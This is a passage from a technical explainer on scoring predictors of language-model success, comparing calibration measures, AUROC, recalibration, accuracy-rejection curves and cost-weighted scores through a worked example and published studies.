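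The measured error can also depend on how the program treats bin edges. With 20 bins of equal width, C's forecast of 0.95 lies on a boundary. If the program puts it in the top bin with 0.999, C's RMS error is 0.089, and if it puts it in the bin below, the error is 0.166. Such problems are more likely with capable subject models, because most forecasts for them lie above 0.9 and fall into one or two bins. Cruz and colleagues also report ECE with quantile bins, which hold equal numbers of cases and so divide a crowded range more finely.

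Narrow bins cause the opposite error. In a finite sample, even a calibrated predictor usually has some gap in each bin by chance, and ECE ignores the sign of these gaps, so they add up instead of canceling. In a bin of m cases that each succeed with probability p, the average size of the chance gap is roughly 0.8 × √(p(1 − p)/m). For a perfectly calibrated predictor with forecasts near 0.9 and ten equally full bins, that gives an expected ECE of 0.024 on 1,000 cases and 0.05 on 250. With one case per bin, ECE becomes the average absolute error, which was 0.18 for A.

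This inflation is also smaller for predictors that use few distinct forecasts. On 100 new questions drawn at random from the same mixture of easy and hard ones, A's expected ECE would be about 0.024 and B's about 0.028. Both are perfectly calibrated, but B has two groups in which chance gaps can arise and A has only one. On a small test, A therefore gets a better calibration score on average, even though it gives every question the same forecast.

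The number of bins is thus a compromise. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found that the number of bins that gives the least bias grows with the sample size. *Information-theoretic Generalization Analysis for Expected Calibration Error* (2024) derives a bound on the total bias that, even with the best number of bins, shrinks only with the cube root of the number of test cases, so halving the bound takes eight times as many cases.

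*V-ECE* (2026) proposes a way to estimate calibration error without bins. For yes-or-no outcomes, the evaluator uses one part of the data to learn which forecasts are too low and which are too high, then averages over the remaining cases, taking outcome minus forecast where forecasts are too low and forecast minus outcome where they are too high. If all the learned directions are right, this average is an unbiased estimate of the calibration error. A wrong direction biases the estimate in proportion to the calibration gap at that forecast, so mistakes about nearly calibrated forecasts have little effect. Chance gaps no longer add up for a calibrated predictor, because the directions are learned from separate cases.

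Evaluators who prefer bins can at least estimate the effect of chance on the ECE by simulating outcomes many times, with the predictor's forecasts as the true probabilities, and computing the ECE each time. If the real ECE is within the range of the simulated values, the test gives no evidence of miscalibration.

### Why a constant predictor has no calibration error

*Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) proves that a predictor that always forecasts the base accuracy has, like A, an RMS calibration error of zero. All its forecasts fall into one bin, so the average forecast and the success rate in that bin both equal the base accuracy. The same proof works for ECE and for any set of bins.

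Nobody knows the base accuracy before running the test, so in practice a constant predictor would have to use the accuracy from earlier results. If that accuracy was 0.92 and the model now scores 0.90, the predictor's ECE is 0.02, which is still better than most predictors achieve.

Matta and colleagues also point out that calibration depends on the test as well as the predictor. A's forecast of 0.90 matches the subject model's success rate only when 80 percent of the questions are easy and 20 percent are hard. If the numbers were equal, the model would score 78 percent and A's ECE would be 0.12. B's ECE would stay at 0 as long as the success rate for each kind of question did not change. Matta and colleagues use the example of a test containing only questions the model answered wrongly, on which a constant predictor is miscalibrated. That test is too harsh because it selects cases by their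 outcome, and B would fail it too. Splitting the test by topic or difficulty is fairer. Cruz and colleagues describe a stricter form of calibration, which requires forecasts to match observed frequencies within each group of cases as well as overall. If the groups are the easy and hard questions, B meets this requirement and A does not.

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, want every benchmark to report a calibration score. They found no calibration results in the technical reports for nine recent model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They argue in part that if two models are both right 90 percent of the time, the one with calibrated confidence is more useful, because users can tell from its confidence which answers are wrong. But identifying wrong answers requires discrimination, which a calibrated predictor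 can lack. A is a calibrated predictor of a model that is right 90 percent of the time, yet its forecasts don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense do note that forecasting the overall accuracy pushes ECE toward zero, which is a good reason not to report ECE alone.

### Measuring discrimination by counting pairs

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen success received a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting half. One can compute it by pairing every success with every failure. The worked example has 900 successes and 100 failures, which makes 90,000 pairs. For B, they divide as follows:

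| Success | Failure | Number of pairs | Result | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy (0.98) | Hard (0.58) | 784 × 84 = 65,856 | Success higher | 65,856 |
| Easy (0.98) | Easy (0.98) | 784 × 16 = 12,544 | Tie | 6,272 |
| Hard (0.58) | Hard (0.58) | 116 × 84 = 9,744 | Tie | 4,872 |
| Hard (0.58) | Easy (0.98) | 116 × 16 = 1,856 | Failure higher | 0 |

The points add up to 77,000, so the AUROC is 77,000 / 90,000 = 0.856. For A and D, all 90,000 pairs are ties, so both have an AUROC of 0.5. Perfect separation would give 1, and an AUROC below 0.5 means failures tend to receive the higher forecasts.

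Language models often state round numbers such as 90 or 95 percent, so the treatment of ties matters. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense define AUROC as the chance that a success has a strictly higher forecast than a failure. Taken literally, this definition gives no credit for ties, so B would score 0.73 and A would score 0.

The name stands for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". To draw the curve, an evaluator accepts every case with a forecast above some cutoff, then lowers the cutoff step by step, each time plotting the share of successes accepted against the share of failures accepted. With a cutoff between B's two forecasts, the accepted cases are the easy questions, which include 87 percent of the successes and 16 percent of the failures. The curve runs from the bottom left corner through that point to the top right corner, and the area under it is again 0.856.

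C also has an AUROC of 0.856, because it ranks the questions in the same order as B. Any change that preserves the order of the forecasts, including ties, leaves the AUROC the same. If B forecast 0.02 for easy questions and 0.01 for hard ones, its AUROC would still be 0.856, but anyone who believed those forecasts would stop using the model, even though it is right 90 percent of the time.

| Predictor | ECE | RMS calibration error | AUROC |
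|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 0.856 |
| C | 0.089 | 0.166 | 0.856 |
| D | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.5 |

ECE and AUROC together distinguish all four predictors, but neither does so alone. Cruz and colleagues found the same pattern as C's in a study of 17 language models. They gave the models descriptions of people from US census data and asked about facts such as whether a person earned more than $50,000. These outcomes concerned people rather than language models, but the scoring problem is the same. The probabilities that the models assigned to the answer options had high AUROC but were widely miscalibrated. Models tuned to follow instructions were overconfident, while models without that tuning were underconfident. Asking the instruction-tuned models to state a numerical probability greatly improved their calibration but slightly reduced their AUROC.

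### What recalibration can repair

Recalibration replaces each forecast with a better probability learned from past results. The simplest method, which turned C into B earlier, uses the success rate observed in past cases with the same forecast.

If forecasts take many different values, there may be too few past cases for each one. Platt scaling deals with this by fitting a smooth curve with only two adjustable numbers. One version works with log-odds, where the log-odds of a probability p is ln(p/(1 − p)):

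new log-odds = s × old log-odds + t

The evaluator chooses the s and t that minimize log loss on past cases. For C, these are s = 0.90 and t = −2.33, which make both of its forecasts match the observed rates. Any positive s keeps the forecasts in the same order, so the AUROC doesn't change.

Often only a little data is needed. With 200 past results on hard questions, the estimated success rate has a standard error of 0.035. With 20, the standard error is 0.11, which is imprecise but still much smaller than C's original error of 0.37. The evaluator should measure the improvement on cases not used in the fitting, because a flexible enough curve can match any set of past results.

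Recalibration can also turn D into A by replacing forecasts of 1 with 0.90. It can't turn A into B, because it gives the same new forecast to all cases that had the same old one. To improve A, a developer would have to give it more information about the questions.

Poor discrimination is a more serious fault than poor calibration for users who have past results, because they can use those results to correct the probabilities. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense rate AUROC as less interpretable and less useful for deployment than a measure of calibration. That is reasonable for someone who reads a stated confidence of 95 percent in a chat window and has no record to check it against. But AUROC is a better guide for a company that has logged thousands of outcomes and is choosing a predictor. The correction works only while the relationship between forecasts and outcomes stays the same, so a new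 version of the subject model may require a new correction.

### Predictors of question answering

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* is the largest of the studies to report both measures, covering 15 language models and 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. GPT-4o rated each question on 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural science, and a 19th rating captured how hard the answer is to guess. For each subject model, the researchers trained a random forest to predict success from these 19 ratings. They compared it with a random forest that used an averaged numerical representation of the question's words, and with a Llama 3.1 8B model they fine-tuned on the question text.

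The table gives averages over the 15 subject models, with more weight for the more accurate ones. The predictors had trained on the familiar tasks, but with different questions. The researchers had left the new benchmarks out of the training data entirely.

| Predictor | AUROC, familiar tasks | ECE, familiar tasks | AUROC, new benchmarks | ECE, new benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.839 | 0.011 | 0.747 | 0.037 |
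| Averaged words | 0.805 | 0.032 | 0.480 | 0.114 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.840 | 0.043 | 0.692 | 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the demand ratings and the fine-tuned Llama discriminate equally well and differ only in calibration, which recalibration could probably fix. The ECE of 0.011 is about as low as the test can measure, since with this many questions in ten bins, chance alone can raise it by as much as 0.01. On new benchmarks, the demand ratings discriminate better than the other predictors, and recalibration could not remove that difference.

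The results for individual models show why both columns are necessary. For OpenAI's o1, which answered 84 percent of the questions correctly, the AUROC of the demand-based predictor fell from 0.853 on familiar tasks to 0.710 on new benchmarks, but its ECE rose only from 0.011 to 0.015, so the ECE alone would not have revealed the loss of discrimination. For GPT-4o, the AUROC fell less, from 0.882 to 0.826, but the ECE rose from 0.014 to 0.058. The predictor based on averaged words did worse than chance for GPT-4o on new benchmarks, with an AUROC of 0.398. Reversing its forecasts would have given 0.602, but nobody could have known to reverse them without results from those benchmarks.

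The random forest that used the demand ratings took about four seconds to train for each subject model, and the fine-tuned Llama took 300 hours on one graphics processor. The four seconds don't include producing the ratings, which required GPT-4o to read every question. The AUROCs pool questions from many tasks, so part of the score comes from telling hard tasks from easy ones.

Matta and colleagues compared three ways of measuring a model's confidence after it has answered. They had a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model answer 1,500 short factual questions 16 times each. The first method asked the model to state the probability that its answer was correct. The second, a version of the P(True) method described earlier, used the probability that the model assigned to "true". The third used the share of the 16 answers that agreed in meaning with the one under assessment.

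Agreement between answers did best on both measures. Its RMS calibration error was 0.251, against 0.778 and 0.700 for the other two methods, and its AUROC was 0.825, against 0.559 and 0.596. The other two methods gave nearly all answers, right or wrong, a confidence close to 100 percent. A constant predictor set to the model's accuracy would have had a calibration error of 0, better than all three methods, but an AUROC of only 0.5. The agreement method requires running the model 16 times, so it can help someone decide whether to trust an answer but not whether to ask for one.

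In a smaller comparison on 200 questions, Matta and colleagues tested the agreement method on Llama 3.1 70B and on a version that Nvidia had trained further on human feedback. With the Nvidia version, the method's calibration error improved from 0.365 to 0.325, but its AUROC fell from 0.591 to 0.498, which is about chance. Reporting only the calibration error would have made this change look like an improvement. One pair of models is weak evidence about training on human feedback in general.

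Neither measure checks whether a predictor's forecasts are consistent with each other. Matta and colleagues tested this with questions that require two facts, where the second can be found only with the first. Giving the model the first fact makes the task strictly easier, so its confidence should not fall. Confidence fell on 31 percent of the questions when measured by the agreement method, but on only 4.9 percent when the model stated it. The second figure was low mainly because almost every stated confidence was already close to 100 percent.

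### Coding agents that forecast their own success

Barkan and colleagues asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to forecast their success on 1,140 Python tasks before attempting them. The model families ranked differently on overconfidence than on AUROC. In the Claude family, overconfidence fell steadily and AUROC tended to rise as the models got stronger. The Llama and GPT families did not show this trend. Still, most Claude models had a lower AUROC than several Llama and GPT models.

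Another of their experiments shows the value of calibration in making decisions. The researchers offered each model a series of nine contracts for coding tasks, half of which it could solve. A correct solution earned $1 and a wrong one lost $1, so accepting every contract earned nothing on average. A model could profit only by declining tasks it was likely to fail. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned from its failures and came to accept only about half of the contracts, and its profits rose even though its AUROC did not improve. GPT-4.1's AUROC improved slightly, but it hardly changed how many contracts it accepted, and its profit stayed near zero. Sonnet already had some ability to tell feasible tasks from infeasible ones, and it began to profit once it used that ability. Its stated probabilities fell much less than its acceptance rate, so caution contributed to the improvement along with better calibration.

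Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied longer tasks. They had three models attempt 100 problems chosen at random from SWE-bench Pro, a software benchmark that requires changes to several files at once. Separate copies of each model estimated the chance of success. One copy gave its estimate before the attempt and could read the task and the existing code but not run anything. Another gave its estimate after the attempt and also saw the proposed solution. A third did the same but was told to look for bugs first.

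| Subject model | Base accuracy | AUROC before | AUROC after | AUROC after, seeking bugs | ECE before | ECE after | ECE after, seeking bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 0.35 | 0.62 | 0.58 | 0.55 | 0.35 | 0.42 | 0.30 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.22 | 0.53 | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.53 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.27 | 0.64 | 0.55 | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.37 | 0.24 |

The forecasts were severely overconfident throughout. After seeing its solutions, Gemini gave them an average 77 percent chance of being correct, but only 22 percent of them were correct. Its forecasts before the attempts averaged 99 percent, which left almost no room to rank one task above another. In all nine combinations of model and method, a constant forecast of the model's true success rate would have had a better Brier score.

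For all three models, forecasts made before the attempt had a higher AUROC than those from the ordinary review afterward, although the reviewer had more information. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking solution makes the reviewer more confident and draws its attention away from the difficulty of the task. But the evidence for the difference is weak. With 100 tasks, the 95 percent confidence interval for GPT's AUROC is 0.50 to 0.75 before the attempt and 0.46 to 0.70 after it, and none of the differences is statistically significant. If timing made no difference, all three models would still have a higher AUROC before the attempt about one time in eight. Barkan and colleagues ran a similar comparison on 499 tasks from an easier benchmark and found a significantly higher AUROC after the attempt than at its first step for four of ten models, all from OpenAI. It is too early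 to conclude that seeing the solution makes forecasts worse, but it clearly helps less than one would expect.

The instruction to look for bugs lowered ECE for every model, but for different reasons. GPT's forecasts fell by about the same amount on successful attempts (0.11) as on failed ones (0.12), so the instruction made it more pessimistic without making it better at telling good solutions from bad ones. Gemini's forecasts fell by 0.05 on successes and 0.18 on failures, and Claude's by 0.08 and 0.16. This widened the gap between their forecasts for good and bad solutions and raised their AUROCs, though the increases were not statistically significant.

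Recalibrating GPT's forecasts would have been cheaper than having it search for bugs, which more than doubled the cost of a review. When Kaddour and colleagues applied Platt scaling to GPT's ordinary reviews, the ECE fell from 0.42 to 0.01, compared with 0.30 for the search for bugs. The 0.01 is probably too low, because chance alone would give even a perfectly calibrated predictor an ECE of about 0.04 on 100 new tasks. The researchers probably fitted the curve to the same tasks they used to measure ECE, which automatically makes the average forecast match the success rate. With an AUROC of 0.58, the recalibrated forecasts can't be much more useful than a constant forecast of 35 percent.

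Two other results from the same study show one measure improving while the other worsens. When Kaddour and colleagues took the higher of GPT's forecasts from before and after each attempt, they got their best AUROC for that model, 0.68, but also their worst ECE, 0.44. Taking the lower forecast gave an AUROC of 0.57 and an ECE of 0.32. They also had a copy of Claude watch attempts in progress. A quarter of the way through, its forecasts averaged 58 percent, with an ECE of 0.31 and an AUROC of 0.62. By the halfway point, the average had dropped to 37 percent, closer to the true success rate of 27 percent, and the ECE had improved to 0.19. But the forecasts had fallen for successful and failing attempts alike, and the AUROC was down to 0.52.

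## Grading a predictor by which cases it lets the user reject

A user who gets a forecast before running the subject model can reject the cases with the lowest forecasts and rely on the model for the rest. For this user, a good predictor removes many failures with few rejections. The user cannot work out from an AUROC of 0.856 how many cases they must reject to get the accuracy they need.

### The accuracy-rejection curve

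To draw the curve, an evaluator sorts the cases by forecast and computes the subject model's accuracy on all of them. The evaluator then rejects the case with the lowest forecast, recomputes accuracy on the remaining cases, and repeats until one case is left. The horizontal axis shows the share of cases rejected, and the vertical axis shows accuracy on the remaining cases.

With B, the user rejects the 200 hard questions first. The model answers 784 of the remaining 800 easy questions correctly, so accuracy rises from 90 to 98 percent. It stays at 98 percent as the user rejects more, because B gives every easy question the same forecast. C ranks the questions in the same order, so it has the same curve.

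A gives all 1,000 questions the same forecast, so sorting by forecast does not determine which to reject first. Some programs leave tied cases in the order of the data file. If the file listed the wrong answers first, A would seem to find all 100 failures before rejecting any successes. *ShiftGuard* (2026), a study of image classifiers, avoids this by using the expected error rate when cases with exactly equal scores come in random order. Under this rule, rejecting by A's forecast leaves the model with 90 percent accuracy at every rejection rate. When B has rejected half of the hard questions, 42 of those 100 are failures on average, and the model is right on 842 of the remaining 900.

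| Share rejected | Accuracy with A or D | Accuracy with B or C | Accuracy with a perfect ordering |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90% | 93.6% | 100% |
| 20% | 90% | 98% | 100% |
| 50% | 90% | 98% | 100% |

Many papers plot the same information as a risk-coverage curve. Coverage is the share of cases accepted, and risk is the error rate on those cases, so the curve is the accuracy-rejection curve flipped along both axes.

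### Summaries of the curve

The area under the accuracy-rejection curve is the model's accuracy on accepted cases, averaged over all rejection rates. It is 0.900 for A and 0.971 for B. A perfect ordering, which rejects all 100 failures first, reaches only 0.995, because accuracy is below 100 percent until the last failure is rejected. The area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC) is 1 minus the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, so lower is better. It is 0.100 for A and 0.029 for B.

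An area of 0.971 sounds nearly perfect, but random rejection already gives 0.900. The prediction rejection ratio corrects for this by measuring how far the predictor gets from random to perfect. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026), a study of uncertainty in language models, defines it as

prediction rejection ratio = (area with the predictor − area with random rejection) / (area with a perfect ordering − area with random rejection).

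For B, this is 0.0714 / 0.0948 = 0.75. A scores 0, and a predictor that rejects successes before failures has a negative ratio.

Many users care about only one point on the curve, where they accept as many cases as possible without exceeding the error rate they can tolerate. At a tolerance of 5 percent, a user of B can accept the 800 easy questions, which gives 80 percent coverage with a 2 percent error rate. A user of A can't accept any questions, because the error rate is 10 percent however many they reject. With either predictor, users can accept every question at a tolerance of 10 percent and none at 1 percent.

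The user of B can accept more cases and stay within the 5 percent error limit. If they add 64 hard questions chosen at random, they can expect about 43 errors in 864 accepted cases, just under 5 percent. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021) prove in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* that random acceptance can be part of the best strategy. They study three goals: the lowest total loss when rejections carry a penalty, the highest coverage under an error limit, and the lowest error rate at a required coverage. For all three, the best strategy accepts cases whose risk of failure is below a threshold, rejects those above it, and where necessary accepts a random share of those exactly on it. The same ordering of cases by risk therefore works for every goal, with only the threshold changing.

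The 64 hard questions also show a weakness of error tolerances. A tolerance limits the average error over accepted cases, so the user stays within 5 percent while relying on answers that have a 42 percent chance of being wrong. If those answers matter individually, the user needs to limit the risk of each case, which requires trustworthy probabilities.

Coverage at a tolerance is also easy to overstate. If the evaluator picks the threshold on the same cases used to measure the error rate, luck partly determines the threshold. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026), which applies rejection to identifying molecules, checks on held-out data that the error rate stays below the target. Even then, the estimate can be rough. Five errors in 100 accepted cases are compatible with a true error rate from about 2 to 11 percent.

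### How a few confident failures dominate the area

In *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024) object to averaging error rates over all levels of coverage. At low coverage, the error rate is calculated from few cases, so one failure among the most trusted cases raises it sharply. That same failure also raises the error rate at every higher level of coverage. They add that the area under the accuracy-rejection curve has the same flaw because it contains the same information.

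*A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues, 2025) proves that AURC is a weighted average of the errors. Each error has weight −ln(1 − G), where G is the share of cases with a forecast no higher than its own. The weights average 1 over all cases. A failure in the middle of the ranking has a weight of 0.69, one at the 99th percentile 4.6, and one at the 99.9th 6.9. In the worked example, the 16 failures on easy questions therefore make up 68 percent of B's AURC, although there are 84 failures on hard ones.

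Two predictors can have the same AUROC but different AURCs. For example, two predictors each rank the same 20 cases, of which 2 are failures. The first predictor ranks the failures first and last, and the second ranks them 10th and 11th. Both have an AUROC of 0.5, but the first has an AURC of 0.182 and the second has an AURC of 0.072.

Traub and colleagues would count undetected failures as a share of all cases instead of accepted ones. At 80 percent coverage, B has 16 undetected failures, which is 2 percent of the accepted cases but 1.6 percent of all cases. Averaging this second figure over every level of coverage gives the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve, or AUGRC. Its value is

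AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × acc × (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)²

where acc is the base accuracy. For B, this is 0.144 × 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.018. For A, it is 0.5 × 0.09 + 0.005 = 0.050, and the 0.005 on its own is the score of a perfect ordering. AUGRC is also the probability that a randomly drawn case is a failure and has a higher forecast than a second randomly drawn case, with ties counting half. The weight of a failure now rises in a straight line with its rank, so the most trusted failure counts only twice as much as one in the middle. The two predictors in the small example get the same score.

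Traub and colleagues ranked 13 ways of measuring an image classifier's confidence on six datasets, and on five of them the top three methods changed when AUGRC replaced AURC. On CIFAR-10, a well-known set of small photographs, one method had a more accurate classifier and a better ordering but a worse AURC than another method. A handful of confident errors, out of the better method's 446, were enough to reverse the result. The images behind those few errors were ambiguous or wrongly labeled, so AURC, like log loss, is sensitive to mistakes in the answer key.

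The objection is weaker for users who will accept only the few safest cases, because a failure at the top of the ranking is the worst kind for them and deserves a large penalty. But AURC gives as much weight to accepting between 0 and 10 percent of cases as to accepting between 80 and 90 percent, and few people would run a model if they had to reject nearly every case.

The formula implies that AUGRC ranks two predictors of the same subject model exactly as AUROC does, because acc is the same for both. In such a comparison, AUGRC provides a more concrete unit but no new information. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026), a study of rejection in rare-disease diagnosis, confirmed the formula on its own results to within 0.00001 and therefore did not treat AUGRC as a separate check.

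### PredictaBoard

PredictaBoard is the largest application of rejection curves to predictors of language models. In it, Pacchiardi and colleagues grade subject models and predictors in pairs. Their main score is coverage at error tolerances of 5, 10 and 20 percent, and they use the area under the accuracy-rejection curve as a summary.

The researchers collected the question-by-question results of 41 language models on MMLU-Pro, a set of 11,383 difficult multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects. For 38 of the models, they also had results on the 5,761 questions of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. The predictors' only input was the text of a question, which the researchers converted into numbers in four ways, from counts of short word sequences to representations produced by an OpenAI model. They used three types of classifier with each version, which gave 12 predictors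 for each language model and 492 pairs of predictor and model. They trained the predictors on one part of MMLU-Pro, then tested them on another part and on BIG-Bench Hard, where both the questions and the kinds of task were new.

Even on MMLU-Pro, most predictors performed close to chance, with AUROCs slightly above or below 0.5, and only a few came near 0.7. The best pairs reached only about 0.15 on Winkler's score, a rescaled Brier score that gives a constant predictor 0 and a perfect one 1. None of the four text representations was consistently the best. Small language models that the team trained for the same task did worse than these simple classifiers.

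At an error tolerance of 20 percent, the top pairs still had good coverage. Coverage dropped drastically once the required accuracy rose to 90 percent or more, and beyond 95 percent it was near zero for every pair. The subject models' own errors explain only part of this drop. The most accurate subject model, a version of GPT-4o, answered 75 percent of the questions correctly, so a perfect predictor would have let its users accept about 94 percent of the questions at a tolerance of 20 percent, 83 percent at 10 percent and 79 percent at 5 percent. Because this maximum falls slowly, most of the drop came from the predictors' failure to find enough questions the model was nearly sure to get right.

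The ranking of the pairs also changed with the accuracy users required. Pacchiardi and colleagues show two pairs whose curves cross, so one has higher coverage when users require 80 percent accuracy and the other when they require 90 percent. No single number can rank crossing curves for every user, and an evaluator who reports only the area under them hides the crossing.

Coverage was lower on BIG-Bench Hard, and the pairs that did best there were not the ones that did best on MMLU-Pro. Calibration declined most. A developer who picked a pair by its results on the familiar questions would therefore have had little assurance that it would do well on new ones.

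Pacchiardi and colleagues also examined the worst mistakes of one of their best pairs, a simple classifier that forecast GPT-4o's performance. The questions that GPT-4o failed despite the classifier rating them safest were mostly short, and many looked straightforward. It succeeded on some very long questions that the classifier had rated riskiest, many of them about law or engineering, including a legal problem given a 35 percent chance of success. They conclude that the forecasts were reasonable and the model's behavior was odd. Another reading is that the classifier had learned to treat length and subject as signs of difficulty, which works on average but cannot identify which short questions the model will fail.

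### Scoring the model and the predictor together

Pacchiardi and colleagues grade a model and its predictor as a pair because, if predictors were graded alone, the predictor of a model that always fails could win without any skill. Such a pair gets zero coverage, because the model has no successes to accept. They also want developers to build models that fail in predictable ways, even if average accuracy drops somewhat. In their example, one car detects pedestrians reliably by day and fails predictably at night, while another is better overall but fails at random. The first is safer because its owner knows when to take over.

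The drawback is that the subject model's base accuracy can decide the result. Suppose a new subject model answers 990 of the 1,000 questions correctly, and its predictor forecasts 0.99 every time. At a tolerance of 5 percent, this pair has a coverage of 100 percent, and its area under the accuracy-rejection curve is 0.990. It beats B paired with the old model, which has 80 percent and 0.971, although the new model's predictor does not distinguish between questions. Its AUGRC is 0.005, the same as a perfect ordering for the old model. In PredictaBoard, too, the best pairs all included subject models from the most accurate quarter.

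This answer is right for someone choosing what to deploy, because the new model makes fewer errors than the old one does even with B's help, but wrong for someone choosing between prediction methods. Traub and colleagues defend joint scoring partly because a method of measuring confidence usually changes the classifier too, since developers often train the two together. That reason does not apply to a separate predictor that reads the question and leaves the subject model unchanged.

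Joint scores have caused this confusion in related work on teaching language models to decline questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) found that the apparent advantage of training a model to abstain came largely from better answers, not from better decisions about when to abstain. It notes that earlier research on image classifiers reached the same conclusion.

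*Beyond Confidence* (2026) asked six language models to rate their confidence, the effort required, or their ability before attempting a task. When answers were ranked by confidence, the area under the accuracy-coverage curve ranged from 0.385 for a Llama model to 0.663 for Gemini. These figures don't show which model predicts its own success better, because the area also depends on how often the model is correct. A model that answers two thirds of the questions correctly would get an area of about 0.667 by ranking its answers at random, so 0.663 would be a worthless result for that model, though a good one for a model that answers half correctly.

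Comparisons within one model are more informative, because the model's accuracy is the same whichever rating is used to rank the tasks. Effort was the best signal for Gemini, with an area of 0.719, and for Llama, with 0.436. Confidence was best for the other four models, though for DeepSeek the three signals were within 0.005 of each other. The prediction rejection ratio would make these results comparable across models. Reporting base accuracy beside the area would be nearly as useful, since base accuracy determines both the random and the perfect area.

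### When errors and rejections have known costs

Rejection curves depend only on the order of the forecasts. The order is enough when decisions share a fixed budget, so the reviewer with time to check 200 answers can use C just as well as B. Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, distinguish this situation from one where the user decides each case on its own merits. The user then has to compare each probability with a threshold, so the probability itself has to be right.

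Suppose the penalty is 10 for accepting an error, 1 for rejecting a case and 0 for accepting a correct answer. Accepting a case with forecast probability a of being correct has an expected penalty of 10(1 − a), which is below 1 when a is above 0.9. As with checking answers, accepting is better when the risk of failure is below the ratio of the rejection penalty to the error penalty. Franc and colleagues trace this rule to work by Chow in 1970.

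A user of B accepts the easy questions, forecast at 0.98, and rejects the hard ones, forecast at 0.58. The 16 errors add 160 to the penalty and the 200 rejections add 200, for a total of 360. C's forecasts of 0.999 and 0.95 are both above the threshold of 0.9, so a user of C accepts everything and gets a penalty of 1,000 from 100 errors. C orders the questions as well as B does, but its user doesn't benefit because C's forecast for the hard questions is too high for the threshold to reject them.

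The table gives the total penalty over the 1,000 questions for other values of the error penalty, with the penalty for a rejection fixed at 1. A user who rejected exactly the 100 failures would have a total penalty of 100 in every row.

| Cost of an error | Accept above | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 200 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 500 | 280 | 500 | 500 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 1,000 | 360 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
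| 15 | 0.933 | 1,000 | 440 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 30 | 0.967 | 1,000 | 680 | 680 | 3,000 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,800 | 10,000 |

B is never worse than the others. When the penalty for an error is small, B has no advantage, because even a 58 percent chance of success is worth taking. At a penalty of 100, it has no advantage over A, because even a 2 percent risk is too high and the user rejects everything. The choice between A and C depends on the user's penalty. C does better at 30, because the threshold happens to fall between its two forecasts, and A does better at 15 or 100.

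A user of C who has past results can easily use them to choose a better threshold. Any threshold between 0.95 and 0.999 separates the easy questions from the hard ones and reduces the loss from 1,000 to 360. Flores and colleagues, citing earlier work, point out that finding the best threshold from data amounts to recalibrating the forecasts.

C's fault also occurs in practice. In *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems*, Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio (2026) had pairs of language models debate a question, then combined their confidence into one probability for the final answer. Adding up the evidence from both models as if it were independent made the result overconfident, because models that have read each other's arguments partly repeat the same evidence. Multiplying the combined log-odds by a single factor below 1 improved both ECE and the Brier score. It did not change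 the order of the answers, so the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, the study's main measure of confidence, also stayed the same. If the researchers had reported only that area, they would have missed both the overconfidence and the improvement.

### Proper scores as average costs

An evaluator who doesn't know how much errors will harm the eventual users can fall back on the Brier score or log loss, which average over many possible levels of harm.

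As before, c is the loss from a rejection divided by the loss from an error. An ordinary user rejects a case when its stated risk, 1 − a, is above c. A user who knew every outcome in advance would reject exactly the failures. Compared with that user, the ordinary user loses an extra c by rejecting a success and an extra 1 − c by accepting a failure, measured in units of the loss from one error.

Now take one case and let c vary evenly from 0 to 1. If the case is a failure, the users with c above 1 − a accept it, and their losses add up to

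∫ (1 − c) dc from 1 − a to 1 = a²/2.

If it is a success, the users with c below 1 − a reject it, and their losses add up to

∫ c dc from 0 to 1 − a = (1 − a)²/2.

Both results are half the squared difference between forecast and outcome, so the average loss over all users is half the Brier score. *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) states the result in this form for medical risk models. Flores and colleagues leave out the factor of one half, which does not change any ranking.

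With the log-loss weights given earlier, 1/(c(1 − c)), the integrals are −ln(1 − a) for a failure and −ln a for a success. *Every pooling rule has its world* (2026) checked this numerically for several ways of combining forecasts, and the weighted area between the cost curves matched the difference in log score to four decimal places.

The loss at a single value of c is a proper score, but not a strictly proper one. As *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) explains, it depends only on which side of the threshold a forecast is on. At a threshold of 0.9, C's forecasts of 0.95 and 0.999 are equivalent. Averaging over all thresholds makes the score strictly proper, because any wrong forecast is then on the wrong side of some user's threshold.

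The result depends on how users choose their thresholds. *Threshold Choice Methods* (2011) derives it for users who treat the stated probability as accurate and set the threshold only by how bad each kind of error would be for them. Users who tune the threshold on past results would do as well with C as with B, so for them the Brier score penalizes C too much.

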